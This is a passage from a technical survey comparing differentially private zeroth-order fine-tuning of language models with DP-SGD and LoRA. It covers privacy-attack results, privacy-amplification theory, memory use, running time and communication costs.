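The last column is calculated from the privacy guarantee rather than measured. The calculation treats the whole run as a single Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵, for which the best possible attack has an AUC of Φ(μ/√2), where μ is the ratio of sensitivity to noise. DP-SGD's score at ε = 0.5 is slightly above this maximum, probably because of sampling error, so differences of about one point mean little.

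Without noise, zeroth-order training leaked much less than SGD, but the attack's AUC of 71.4 was still far above guessing. That is close to its AUC against DP-SGD at ε = 10. The similar scores do not mean that zeroth-order training without noise has an ε of 10, because the attack also missed much of what DP-SGD could reveal at that level.

At ε = 1, the attack worked almost equally well on the two private methods. At ε = 4 and ε = 10, it worked less well on DP-ZO, although both methods had the same formal guarantee. The design of the canaries may partly explain the difference. Each canary contains a new token that no other record uses, so in gradient-based training it has a large effect on the few weights that represent that token. A zeroth-order step moves all the trained weights along a random direction, which spreads the effect out and makes it harder for this attack to detect.

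A better-informed attacker who has the random seeds and published step sizes of a DP-ZO run can rebuild the model at every step and calculate a suspected record's loss difference there. If the record was in the training data, the step sizes should have a slight positive correlation with its loss differences. The formal guarantee covers this attacker too, but a low score for a weaker attack does not show how well this one would work.

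An average score can also miss serious leaks. If an attack identifies 10% of the training records with certainty and can only guess about the rest, its AUC is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, the same as DP-SGD's score at ε = 1. That AUC alone does not rule out this kind of exposure, but the differential privacy guarantee at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ does. A run without noise has no such guarantee, and the counterexample of Gupta and colleagues shows that an attack can succeed every time on certain data.

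### Releasing only the final weights

Ordinary step-by-step accounting bounds the privacy loss from releasing every intermediate model, but many developers release only the final weights. In *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States*, Chien, Chen and Li prove that the privacy loss can then stop growing with the number of steps. They also answer the question, left open by Gupta and colleagues, of whether random directions can strengthen the protection from added noise.

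If a record affects only the first step, the noise added at every later step makes its effect harder to detect in the final weights. If the loss is also convex and the learning rate is low enough, gradient steps never push two sets of weights further apart, so the effect does not grow while the noise accumulates. Earlier researchers had used this reasoning for private training with gradients, where the noise is isotropic (equally strong in every direction).

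In DPZero, the noise in each step lies only along u. If two runs have weights that differ in a direction perpendicular to u, that step's noise does not hide the difference. Isotropic noise would hide it, but most of that noise would not help protect the current step's data, because the data can affect the weights only along u in that step. With K directions and the same total noise, ordinary accounting gives an ε about √(d/K) times larger for isotropic noise.

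Chien and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds. One step is

θ ← Π[ θ − (η/K) Σₖ sₖuₖ + (η/√K) Σₖ zₖuₖ + (η/√d) z ].

Here sₖ is the average clipped slope along direction uₖ. The directions are orthonormal, so each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Each zₖ is a random number with variance βν², and z is a random vector whose entries have variance (1 − β)ν². If a step takes the weights outside a ball of radius R, Π moves them to the nearest point in the ball. The total noise has an average squared length of η²ν² for any β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 1 gives only directional noise, as in DPZero, and β = 0 gives only isotropic noise.

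### How the proof limits the privacy cost

The proof uses a coupling argument, which compares random processes by letting them share the same random choices. Let A and B be runs with the same directions and noise, on two datasets that differ in one record. The proof adds an imaginary run that is identical to B until some step τ, then gradually moves towards A and reaches it at the final step T.

After step τ, the imaginary run differs from B in two ways. First, it calculates the slopes from A's dataset. This changes each step only along the directions uₖ, and the directional noise hides the change. Second, it moves a little closer to A at each step. This movement can point in any direction, so the isotropic noise has to hide it. The steps before τ matter only through the distance between A and B at τ, which is at most 2R.

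For strongly convex losses, and with m = T − τ steps in which to close the distance, the privacy cost is at most proportional to

(1/ν²) · ( mC²/n² + R²d/(mη²) ),

where C is the clipping threshold on the loss difference divided by 2λ. The first term is the cost of hiding the record's effect on the slopes, and it grows with m. The second is the cost of closing the distance, which is lower when the imaginary run can do so in many small movements. The best m is about nR√d/(ηC), whatever the length of the run. Once T is larger than this, more steps do not increase the bound.

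Even when the loss is convex, a zeroth-order step can move two runs further apart if the random directions are unlucky. The earlier proofs for gradients required that this never happen. Chien and colleagues instead show that a large increase in distance is unlikely, and add its probability to δ.

Orthonormal directions limit how much one record can affect a step. A record can change all K slopes at once, and these changes could reinforce each other if the directions overlapped. When the directions are at right angles, K equal changes combine to only √K times the size of one. Orthonormal directions also make the effect of a step more predictable, because once K is large they capture close to K/d of the squared length of almost any vector. This lowers the probability that the proof has to add to δ. In a model with millions of weights, a few hundred independent random directions are nearly perpendicular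 anyway, so making them exactly orthonormal probably affects the provable privacy bound more than the actual leakage.

Increasing the number of directions, K, also lowers the bound. Once the bound has stopped growing, ε is proportional to 1/√K for a fixed ν. This is because the closed-form result sets the learning rate to K/ℓ, where ℓ is the maximum curvature, and a higher learning rate makes the noise in each step larger relative to the radius R.

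### Why this does not yet help with language models

The closed-form result requires strongly convex losses, and the number of directions it needs depends on the ratio of the loss's lowest curvature to its highest. The estimates here assume n = 1,000, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 6.5 million trained weights, with R, C and ℓ all equal to 1. Each step needs about 195 directions if the lowest curvature is 90% of the highest, as in the paper's plots, and about 1.8 million if it is 1%. In the 90% case, the bound stops growing after about 18,500 steps. Reaching that point with full batches takes about 3,000 times as many evaluations of individual examples as the 75,000-step DP-ZO run of Tang and colleagues.

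Strong convexity also conflicts with the usual explanation for why zeroth-order fine-tuning works, because it requires the loss to curve in every direction. The usual explanation is that the loss has low effective rank, meaning that most of its curvature is in a few directions.

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the theorem still gives a valid bound, but no simple formula for it. Two runs can drift apart at every step, and the trainer has to search numerically for the values of τ, β and the movements towards A that give the lowest bound on privacy loss. Chien and colleagues give numerical examples in which this bound is lower than the one from ordinary accounting. The theorem assumes that every example's loss has limited slope and curvature, and that training keeps the weights inside the ball. An extension covers random batches of a fixed size, but not shuffled data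 processed in order.

Chien and colleagues say that the method is not ready for fine-tuning large language models. They do not know which learning tasks would allow ε ≤ 1 with reasonable accuracy and computation. Their theoretical accuracy result uses a number of steps proportional to the number of trained weights, so training billions of weights would mean billions of steps.

A trainer who relied on this analysis would also have to keep the seeds and step sizes secret, because they would reveal much of the weights' path during training. The trainer therefore couldn't distribute the fine-tuned model as a short list of seeds and numbers, which is one of the conveniences of DP-ZO. For now, a trainer who releases only the final weights of a language model still has to report the ε from step-by-step accounting, even though the true privacy loss may be lower.

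## Memory needed by each method

A training run has to fit into the memory of the available GPUs (graphics processors) before its speed or accuracy matters. What it needs is the sum of five parts:

memory = weights + gradient + optimiser's records + activations + working space for clipping.

Private training with backpropagation can use all five. MeZO, DPZero and DP-ZO use only the weights and whichever layer outputs the forward pass needs at that moment.

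### The formula filled in for Llama-2 7B

Katti and colleagues estimate most of these parts for non-private training. A standard language model with m layers of width w and a vocabulary of V tokens has about 12mw² + 2Vw weights. Suppose the GPU processes b texts of N tokens at once and stores two bytes per number. Backpropagation then keeps activations of about

b · N · m · w · (34 + 5aN/w) bytes,

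where a is the number of attention heads, the parts of each layer that compare tokens with one another. The second term in the brackets counts the tables of attention scores. Each head has a score for every pair of tokens, so these tables grow with the square of the text length.

Llama-2 7B has m = 32, w = 4,096, a = 32 and V = 32,000, which gives 6.7 billion weights, or 13.4 GB. For one text of 2,048 tokens, the term in brackets is 34 + 80 = 114, and the activations take 30.6 GB. Katti and colleagues assume that backpropagation with checkpointing keeps the activations of √m layers, and that MeZO keeps those of one layer. The table shows the results in GB for plain SGD, which keeps no records of past gradients. The LoRA column uses the same formula but treats the gradient's memory as negligible.

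| | Backpropagation, all weights | With checkpointing | LoRA with checkpointing | Forward passes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Gradient | 13.4 | 13.4 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Activations | 30.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Total | 57.4 | 32.2 | 18.8 | 14.4 |

Forward passes alone need a quarter of the memory of plain backpropagation. Backpropagation with LoRA and checkpointing achieves about 90% of that saving and still provides a gradient.

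Storing Adam's running averages would add 26.8 GB when training all the weights at this precision. A zeroth-order version of Adam would normally store them too, but Malladi and colleagues avoid this by recomputing them from saved losses and random seeds.

The estimate for backpropagation is too high for software that uses FlashAttention. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) reports that FlashAttention recomputes the attention module during the backward pass with negligible overhead. Without the score tables, the activations fall from 30.6 to 9.1 GB, and the total for plain backpropagation falls to about 36 GB. The tables matter even more for long texts. Katti and colleagues estimate that at 32,768 tokens, backpropagation needs 25 times as much memory as MeZO, or about 5 times as much with checkpointing. If neither method stores the tables, the formula gives a ratio of about 10 without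 checkpointing.

The estimate for MeZO is a best case, because software may keep buffers for several layers. Katti and colleagues measured 12.5 GB for MeZO on Qwen3-4B with four texts at a time, well above the 8 GB or so that the weights take up at two bytes each.

### Working space for clipping

The extra memory for private backpropagation depends on how the software computes the length of each example's gradient. Ullah and colleagues give formulas for the main methods. The table applies them to a large matrix in Llama-2 7B with 4,096 inputs and about 11,000 outputs. The first row covers the whole model, because that method stores the gradients of all layers together. All figures are for one example.

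| Method | Numbers stored | 2,048 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete per-example gradients | all trained weights | 13.4 GB | 13.4 GB |
| Per-example gradients, one layer at a time | inputs × outputs | 90 MB | 90 MB |
| Ghost clipping | 2 × tokens² | 17 MB | 4.3 GB |
| Randomised clipping with 32 projections | 32 × (tokens + outputs) | 0.8 MB | 2.8 MB |

Mixed ghost clipping, from the group that developed book-keeping, uses whichever of the two middle methods needs less memory for each layer. For this matrix, its working space never exceeds 90 MB per example, which is less than 1% of the memory for the gradient. With 64 examples on the GPU, the working space could still reach 5.8 GB.

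Randomised clipping removes most of that overhead. Ullah and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 1B with long texts and report up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer. The method needed only a slightly higher noise multiplier than exact clipping.

Better clipping can bring private backpropagation down to the memory use of ordinary backpropagation, but no further.

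### Measurements on RoBERTa

Zhang and colleagues measured memory while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, to classify film reviews. They used a batch size of 64 on a GPU with 24 GiB of memory. The table gives their results in MiB (1 MiB is about 1.05 MB), including three differentially private implementations of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

| Training method | Non-private | Private | Increase |
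|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, software by Li and colleagues | 15,820 | 17,126 | 8% |
| AdamW, software by Bu and colleagues | 15,820 | 18,372 | 16% |
| AdamW, software by Yu, Naik and colleagues | 16,960 | 21,494 | 27% |
| LoRA, software by Li and colleagues | 10,366 | 10,496 | 1% |
| LoRA, software by Yu, Naik and colleagues | 11,512 | 11,522 | 0.1% |
| MeZO and DPZero | 2,668 | 2,668 | 0% |

DPZero needs less than a sixth of the memory of the private AdamW run that used the least, and about a quarter of the memory of private LoRA. Zhang and colleagues point out that the saving is larger than in non-private training, but only slightly. Private AdamW uses 6.4 times as much memory as DPZero, while AdamW uses 5.9 times as much as MeZO, so nearly all of the saving comes from leaving out backpropagation.

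The newer software by Bu and colleagues uses more memory than the software by Li and colleagues. The difference probably comes from book-keeping, which saves intermediate results from the backward pass to avoid computing them twice.

LoRA uses 5,454 MiB less memory than training all the weights. Most of the saving is the gradient and AdamW's two running averages, which would take about 4,060 MiB at four bytes per number. The 10,366 MiB that LoRA still uses is mainly activations.

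Katti and colleagues found the same pattern in training without differential privacy. In their tests on Qwen3 models, training only 1% of the weights reduced backpropagation's memory use by about 13% but did not reduce MeZO's.

### Text length

Text length strongly affects how DP-ZO compares with private LoRA. Tang and colleagues measured memory for OPT-2.7B at three text lengths on an 80 GB GPU, using four bytes per number and no checkpointing. The GPU processed two examples at a time and added up the results of two such groups before each update. The figures are in GB.

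| Method | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, all weights | 51.3 | 51.4 | out of memory |
| DP-SGD, all weights, ghost clipping | 32.9 | 39.6 | out of memory |
| DP-SGD, LoRA | 11.4 | 18.1 | out of memory |
| DP-SGD, biases only | 12.2 | 21.3 | out of memory |
| DP-ZO, all weights | 11.6 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| DP-ZO, LoRA | 10.3 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

(Biases are the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. They make up a tiny share of the weights.)

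The weights take about 10 GB. At 128 tokens, ghost clipping needs a little over three times that, which is consistent with storing one copy of the weights, one gradient and one running total of gradients. Plain DP-SGD also stores a gradient for each of the two examples. DP-ZO can process a large batch in small groups without storing a running total of gradients, because its running total is a single number.

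With LoRA, DP-SGD needs almost as little memory as DP-ZO at 128 tokens (11.4 GB compared with 10.3 GB), but 7 GB more at 512 tokens. Training only the biases needs even more memory than LoRA, although it trains fewer weights.

The formula for activations explains why all the first-order runs failed at 2,048 tokens. OPT-2.7B has 32 layers, 32 heads and a width of 2,560. With four bytes per number, the activations for two texts take about 1.7 GB at 128 tokens, 10 GB at 512 and 99 GB at 2,048. Attention scores take up 77 of those 99 GB. An implementation that does not store the scores would need about 22 GB for activations, so LoRA would probably have fitted on the GPU.

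DP-ZO's memory also grows with text length, by about 4 GB between 512 and 2,048 tokens, because the forward pass still has to hold the current layer's outputs. At 2,048 tokens, a single table of attention scores for two texts takes up 1.1 GB.

### The comparison with checkpointing

Tang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both methods used two bytes per number, checkpointed at every block of layers, and processed one example at a time on the GPU. They set a memory limit of 8 GB to represent a phone or similar device.

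DP-ZO used 6.2 GB at 2,048 tokens, including more than 5 GB for the weights. DP-SGD on all the weights stayed above 8 GB because it still has to accumulate gradients. With LoRA, DP-SGD exceeded the limit only when the length reached 2,048 tokens.

Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for private LoRA from more than 80 GB to the same range as DP-ZO, but requires more computation. DP-ZO still has an advantage when the device has room for little more than the weights, though a few extra gigabytes may not matter on a larger GPU.

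### The largest models on given hardware

Malladi and colleagues tested which OPT models fit on different numbers of 80 GB GPUs, using the MultiRC task, whose texts average about 400 tokens. Prefix tuning freezes the original weights, as LoRA does, and trains a few added vectors that the attention layers process as if they were extra tokens.

| GPUs | Adam, all weights | Adam, prefix tuning | MeZO |
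|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7B | 6.7B | 30B |
| 2 | 6.7B | 13B | 66B |
| 4 | 13B | 30B | 66B |
| 8 | 30B | 66B | 175B (projected) |

The number of weights largely explains the last column. At two bytes each, 30 billion weights take 60 GB and 66 billion take 132 GB. For OPT-13B, Adam needed 12 times as much memory as inference when training all the weights and 6 times as much with prefix tuning. These tests did not use checkpointing or FlashAttention, so backpropagation can do better than the columns for Adam show.

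Private training gave similar results. On one 80 GB GPU, Tang and colleagues could use DP-SGD to train all the weights of models with up to 2.7 billion, or models with up to 13 billion using LoRA. On DROP, which has longer passages, LoRA ran out of memory for OPT-13B with or without privacy. DP-ZO with LoRA worked on every model up to OPT-66B, which does not fit on one such GPU. Tang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train all the weights of the two largest models with DP-ZO.

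On their smaller GPU, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on BoolQ with eight texts at a time. DPZero and MeZO each used 7,866 MiB for OPT-1.3B, 11,602 MiB for OPT-2.7B and 20,548 MiB for OPT-6.7B. OPT-13B did not fit. Training all the weights with AdamW ran out of memory even for OPT-1.3B. Their comparison does not include LoRA, but measurements by Tang and colleagues suggest that private LoRA would have fitted with fewer texts at a time, since it needed 18.1 GB for OPT-2.7B with two texts of 512 tokens.

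### Improvements in private backpropagation

Private backpropagation can also train much larger models than these tests suggest. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits they found apply to straightforward implementations of DP-SGD, and they describe two projects that trained larger models with modified clipping methods.

Standard clipping needs the length of an example's whole gradient before it can scale any part of it. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they first have to exchange and combine the lengths of their parts. Group-wise clipping divides the weights into groups, such as layers, and gives each group its own threshold. A GPU can then clip a layer's gradient as soon as the backward pass has computed it. If the thresholds are C₁, C₂ and so on, one example changes the sum by at most √(C₁² + C₂² + …), and the noise has to be scaled to this bound. The disadvantage of group-wise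 clipping is that it can change the direction of an example's gradient as well as its length.

In 2023, He and colleagues privately fine-tuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with group-wise clipping. They used 16 GPUs with 32 GB each, or 512 GB in total. The weights alone take up 350 GB at two bytes each, so even a method with only forward passes would have needed at least 11 of these GPUs.

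Another way to train large models is sharding, which splits the weights, the gradient and the optimiser's records between GPUs. Bu and colleagues built a private version called DP-ZeRO, which is unrelated to DPZero, and scaled it to a model with 100 billion weights. DP-ZeRO supports only clipping by layer or by block. Sharding reduces the memory needed on each GPU, but the total across all GPUs stays about the same.

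FlashDP (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the least memory of the recent implementations. A GPU has a small, fast memory on the chip and a much larger, slower one beside it. Software that stores per-example gradients writes them to the slower memory, then reads them back once to calculate their lengths and again to clip them. FlashDP divides each layer's gradient into blocks that fit on the chip. It adds up the blocks' squared lengths, clips the gradient and adds the noise in one combined operation. Wang and colleagues report that it needs no more memory than non-private training, and that it processed data at 90% of the non-private speed when pretraining Llama-13B on four GPUs. It too clips by layer.

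Google has also used DP-SGD to pretrain VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights released in 2025. The memory needed for clipping is therefore no longer a good general argument against DP-SGD. The remaining argument is that backpropagation must store the gradient and the activations. This argument is strongest when a trainer wants to update all the weights, use long texts or work on a single small GPU.

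The methods also differ in the software work they require. Ghost clipping needs a formula for the gradient length in every type of layer. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* describes how researchers extended such formulas from fully connected layers to convolutional networks and then to Transformers, the architecture of current language models. DP-ZO uses only the losses, so it works with any model that can run a forward pass. To run it on a model split over two GPUs, Tang and colleagues could use a standard library to pass activations between the GPUs.

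### Exchanging one number between workers

Zeroth-order training also reduces the data that computers have to exchange when several of them, called workers, train together. Each worker holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. One step of DP-ZO can go like this:

1. All workers receive the same seed and generate the same direction u from it.
2. Each worker runs the two forward passes on its own examples, clips the loss differences and adds them up.
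3. One worker collects these sums, adds the privacy noise to the total and divides by 2λB to get the step size s.
4. It sends s to the others, and every worker subtracts ηsu from its copy of the weights.

The copies start out identical and receive the same updates, so they stay identical. Each worker can generate u itself, so none has to send a vector. Tang and colleagues estimate that synchronising the workers takes a few bytes per step, for a seed and a two-byte step size. For first-order training with FSDP, a PyTorch sharding tool, they estimate traffic of 1.5 times the size of the model. For OPT-66B at two bytes per weight, that is about 200 GB per step.

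LoRA narrows this gap as well. Malladi and colleagues count 19 million trained weights for LoRA on OPT-66B, so its gradient takes only 38 MB. If every worker has room for the frozen weights, the workers need to exchange only that gradient. This is still millions of times more data than DP-ZO exchanges, which matters over a slow internet connection but much less between GPUs in the same machine.

Noise is added once, to the combined sum, because if each of ten workers added the full noise to its own sum, the total noise would be √10 ≈ 3.2 times larger than necessary. The sums that the workers send therefore contain no noise and are not private. This is harmless if one organisation owns all the workers and the data, but hospitals training a model together would have to protect each sum before sending it.

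### Storing a whole run

As with MeZO, the seeds and step sizes are also a record of the whole run. Tang and colleagues allow four bytes per step for the two together, so 10,000 steps take up 40 kilobytes. With an eight-byte seed and a four-byte step size, the record would take up 120 kilobytes, still well below their upper limit of 1 megabyte. Their main run of 75,000 steps would need 300 kilobytes at four bytes per step.

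For comparison, a full copy of a fine-tuned OPT-66B takes up 132 GB. Malladi and colleagues report that the LoRA weights for this model take up 38 MB and the prefix-tuning weights 12 MB. A developer who keeps hundreds of fine-tuned versions could store one copy of the original model and a short record for each version.

Rebuilding a version of the model takes no forward passes, but the program has to repeat every update in order. For 13 billion weights and 10,000 steps, it has to generate 130 trillion random numbers. It also has to use the same learning rates and random number generator as the original run.

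## Running time: cheaper steps, but many more of them

A training run's total time is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, and papers often report only one. Without a backward pass, a step can be several times faster, but the run is slower overall if it needs ten or a hundred times as many steps.

The time per step depends on the model, batch size, text length, GPU and software. The number of steps is partly a choice. In theory, DPZero needs about r times as many steps as private gradient descent, where r is the model's effective rank. But r is unknown for large language models, so researchers usually pick a number of steps that has worked before.

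### RoBERTa-large: an hour or half an hour

Zhang and colleagues timed private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on film reviews, using one RTX 3090 GPU and a batch size of 64 for every method. DPZero ran for 10,000 steps and the first-order methods for 1,000. The table gives each method's step time and the total time calculated from it.

| Method | Seconds per step | Steps | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
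| DPZero | 0.347 | 10,000 | 58 |
| DP-AdamW, software by Li and colleagues | 2.12 | 1,000 | 35 |
| DP-AdamW, software by Bu and colleagues | 1.55 | 1,000 | 26 |
| DP-AdamW, software by Yu, Naik and colleagues | 2.33 | 1,000 | 39 |
| DP-LoRA, software by Li and colleagues | 1.05 | 1,000 | 18 |
| DP-LoRA, software by Yu, Naik and colleagues | 0.332 | 1,000 | 6 |

A DPZero step takes about a sixth as long as a DP-AdamW step in Li and colleagues' software, but the whole run takes 1.6 times as long. DPZero takes 3 or 10 times as long as private LoRA, depending on which software runs LoRA.

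Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing DPZero's running time directly with that of first-order methods, because running time depends on the implementation. In their own measurements, on the same task with the same model, non-private AdamW took 1.25 seconds per step in Li and colleagues' software but 0.425 seconds in Yu, Naik and colleagues' software.

*FZOO* (2025), a paper on a faster non-private zeroth-order method, also reports step times for RoBERTa-large on film reviews with a batch size of 64, but on an A100 GPU. Adam took 0.393 seconds per step and MeZO took 0.431. A step with backpropagation can therefore take from 0.9 to 3.6 times as long as a MeZO step for the same model, task and batch size.

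Zhang and colleagues measured how much privacy slows each method down. DPZero took 0.6% longer per step than MeZO. Privacy added 70% to AdamW's step time in Li and colleagues' software and made it 5.5 times as long in the software by Yu, Naik and colleagues. For LoRA, the increases were 28% and 10% respectively.

The totals also assume 10,000 steps. The original MeZO experiments on this model used 100,000, which would take DPZero 9.6 hours.

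### OPT-13B: 30 hours or four

Tang and colleagues report that fine-tuning OPT-13B on SQuAD took about four hours for either 10,000 steps of DP-ZO or 200 steps of DP-SGD. Each step therefore took an average of about 1.4 seconds with DP-ZO and 72 seconds with DP-SGD.

The main DP-ZO results come from runs of 75,000 steps. Tang and colleagues say that DP-ZO's running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so each of these runs would take about 30 hours, roughly 7.5 times as long as DP-SGD. At ε = 1, the two methods' F1 scores were practically the same, at 82.28 for DP-ZO and 82.14 for DP-SGD.

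Tuning multiplies the difference in running time because each learning rate tried needs its own run. Tang and colleagues searched five learning rates for each method. At these speeds, that takes 150 hours for DP-ZO and 20 for DP-SGD at a single privacy level. DP-ZO could be tuned on shorter runs, but the best learning rate for 10,000 steps may be too high for 75,000.

Using several GPUs would shorten training, because DP-ZO's workers exchange only a few bytes per step, but a batch of 16 examples leaves little work to divide among them, and the steps must still run one after another.

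### Counting the arithmetic

The number of arithmetic operations in a training step does not depend on the GPU or the software, and a convenient unit for it is one forward pass on one example. In a linear layer, the forward pass multiplies the input by the weights. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size. One calculates the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs, and the other calculates the slopes with respect to the weights. A backward pass therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and a complete first-order step takes about three units per example.

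DP-ZO needs two forward passes per example at each step. Its main run needs 75,000 × 16 × 2 = 2.4 million forward passes, while 200 steps of ordinary backpropagation with a batch size of 64 need the equivalent of 200 × 64 × 3 = 38,400. DP-ZO therefore does about 63 times as much arithmetic.

LoRA reduces the computation in the backward pass from about two units to about one, because the pass calculates slopes for the inputs of the frozen layers but not for their weights.

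Ghost clipping runs a second backward pass, which brings the total to five units when training all the weights. Book-keeping avoids most of this extra work.

With checkpointing, recomputing the activations adds about one more forward pass for each backward pass, as Ahmed and Oyallon describe.

| First-order method | Units per example | Units for 200 steps of 64 examples | DP-ZO's main run does |
|---|---|---|---|
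| LoRA | 2 | 25,600 | 94 times as much |
| LoRA with checkpointing | 3 | 38,400 | 63 times as much |
| All weights, without per-example clipping | 3 | 38,400 | 63 times as much |
| All weights, ghost clipping | 5 | 64,000 | 38 times as much |
| All weights, ghost clipping and checkpointing | 7 | 89,600 | 27 times as much |

The LoRA rows omit the computation for clipping, which is small because each example's gradient covers only the small added matrices. The table also omits the computation of gradient norms for ghost clipping, which becomes large for long texts.

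DP-ZO does 27 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation even in the row least favourable to backpropagation. Its shorter run of 10,000 steps needs 320,000 forward passes, which is still 12.5 times as much arithmetic as LoRA.

Counting forward passes is also less misleading than counting steps, because StructZO's 400 steps use about as many passes as MeZO's 20,000. Yang and colleagues found that these passes take 84% to 93% of StructZO's step time. Choosing the subspace and updating the weights take the rest.

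### Why the hours and the arithmetic disagree

In four hours on OPT-13B, DP-ZO completed 320,000 forward passes, while DP-SGD completed the equivalent of 25,600. The same amount of arithmetic therefore took DP-SGD 12.5 times as long. DP-SGD must have used LoRA, because training all the weights of this model did not fit on the GPU.

Tang and colleagues do not break down the four hours, but several causes are likely. Backpropagation on a 13-billion-parameter model nearly fills an 80 GB GPU, so the GPU can process only a few examples at a time and makes poor use of its parallel hardware. The software also spends time moving activations and per-example gradients in and out of memory. Number formats may matter too, since Tang and colleagues write that DP-ZO works with mixed precision without changes, whereas DP-SGD is much harder to combine with it. Mixed precision does most of the arithmetic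 with two-byte numbers, which is often several times faster than using four-byte numbers.

Better software or a larger GPU could reduce all of these problems. If DP-SGD with LoRA ran at DP-ZO's 22 passes per second, its 200 steps would take about 19 minutes instead of four hours. That estimate is optimistic, but it shows that DP-ZO looks competitive in large part because the baseline is slow. Newer software for private training, such as FlashDP, runs much closer to the speed of ordinary training.

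The timings for RoBERTa-large fit this explanation. DPZero's 10,000 steps need 1.28 million forward passes and LoRA's 1,000 steps need 128,000, so DPZero does 10 times as much arithmetic. DPZero took 10.5 times as long as LoRA with the fast software by Yu, Naik and colleagues, which is close to that ratio. It took only 3.3 times as long as LoRA with the slower software by Li and colleagues.

### Random vectors and clipping

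Besides running forward passes, DP-ZO generates the direction u four times per step, and each time it reads and changes every trained weight. The time this takes depends on the number of trained weights, not on the batch size. Training all of OPT-13B requires 52 billion random numbers per step, even for a batch of one example. With LoRA and 6.5 million trained weights, it requires 26 million, which takes almost no time.

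Timings from the original MeZO experiments give an idea of this cost. Training all the weights of OPT-13B on an 80 GB GPU took 1.93 seconds per step with a batch size of 8 and 2.70 seconds with a batch size of 16. The eight extra examples added 0.77 seconds, so by extrapolation a step with no examples would take about 1.15 seconds. The same calculation gives about 0.2 seconds for OPT-2.7B and 2.6 seconds for OPT-30B. These estimates may be somewhat high, because a GPU often processes larger batches more efficiently.

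This fixed cost may explain why MeZO's steps are sometimes slower than Adam's, even though they need only two-thirds of the arithmetic. In *FZOO*'s measurements, MeZO was faster than Adam on OPT-125M (0.137 seconds per step compared with 0.198) but slower on OPT-1.3B (0.722 compared with 0.581). Both tests used a batch size of 16, so the larger model needed ten times as many random numbers for the same number of examples.

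A larger batch spreads the fixed time per step over more examples, but requires more forward passes. Better software, such as Li and Ding's training system, can make that fixed time very short. When a step uses several directions, evaluating them in parallel also saves time. On RoBERTa-large, the method in *FZOO* took 1.08 seconds per step when it evaluated eight directions one after another and 0.61 seconds when it evaluated them together.

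A different step, per-example clipping, slows first-order methods. Tang and colleagues describe two ways standard software handles it. TensorFlow Privacy can clip the average gradient of a small group of examples, which doesn't slow training but requires more noise. JAX, a machine-learning framework, can calculate the per-example gradients in parallel, but training is still slower than without clipping.

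### Communication between GPUs

The comparison can change for large models, because backpropagation may need several GPUs where a zeroth-order method needs one. Multiple GPUs also have to exchange weights and gradients at every step. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPZero can still be efficient for large models when measured in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. They cite the original MeZO timings, which did not involve privacy. The table combines those timings with the usual 625 steps for Adam and 20,000 for MeZO.

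| Model | Method | Seconds per step | GPUs | Elapsed hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | Adam | 1.33 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | MeZO | 1.40 | 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| OPT-13B | Adam | 13.64 | 4 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| OPT-13B | MeZO | 2.70 | 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| OPT-30B | Adam | 45.61 | 8 | 7.9 | 63.3 |
| OPT-30B | MeZO | 5.90 | 1 | 32.8 | 32.8 |

OPT-13B has five times as many weights as OPT-2.7B, but an Adam step takes ten times as long, even though it runs on four GPUs instead of one. On OPT-30B, MeZO uses about half as many GPU-hours as Adam but takes four times as long to finish.

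Adam needed so many GPUs in these tests because it trained all the weights. LoRA with checkpointing would need fewer and would exchange gradients thousands of times smaller. The zeroth-order advantage in GPU-hours would also disappear if a private run needed many more steps than MeZO did. At 5.90 seconds each, 75,000 steps would take 123 hours.

Published running times for zeroth-order methods may not account for the number of GPUs. *GRZO* reports four to eight hours for fine-tuning Llama3-8B or OPT-13B on one task, without privacy. The machine had eight GPUs, so this is 32 to 64 GPU-hours.

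### Comparisons with checkpointed backpropagation

Most papers on zeroth-order training compare it with backpropagation that stores every activation. *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compares it with checkpointed backpropagation instead. A later version appeared at ICML as *Memory Savings at What Cost?* (2026). Neither version involves differential privacy.

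One of their experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to sort news articles into four categories. All the methods trained only small LoRA matrices and stored the frozen weights at four bits each.

| Method | Trillion operations per step | Steps until convergence | Total, relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 434 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Zeroth-order, one direction | 289 | 8,700 | 3.8 |
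| Zeroth-order, ten directions | 2,887 | 8,400 | 37 |
| Zeroth-order, estimates combined over many steps | 289 | 75,000 | 33 |

A zeroth-order step with one direction needs 0.66 times as many operations as a step of checkpointed backpropagation, which matches the count of two units for a zeroth-order method and three for LoRA with checkpointing. With a batch size of 40, a backpropagation step also took about 1.5 times as long as a zeroth-order step. The number of operations is a good guide to the time per step when both methods run in the same software and neither has to clip gradients.

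Using ten directions multiplied the computation per step by ten but hardly reduced the number of steps. In theory, the number of steps should fall more than this when the learning rate is well tuned. Panchal and colleagues did find that extra directions raised the final accuracy.

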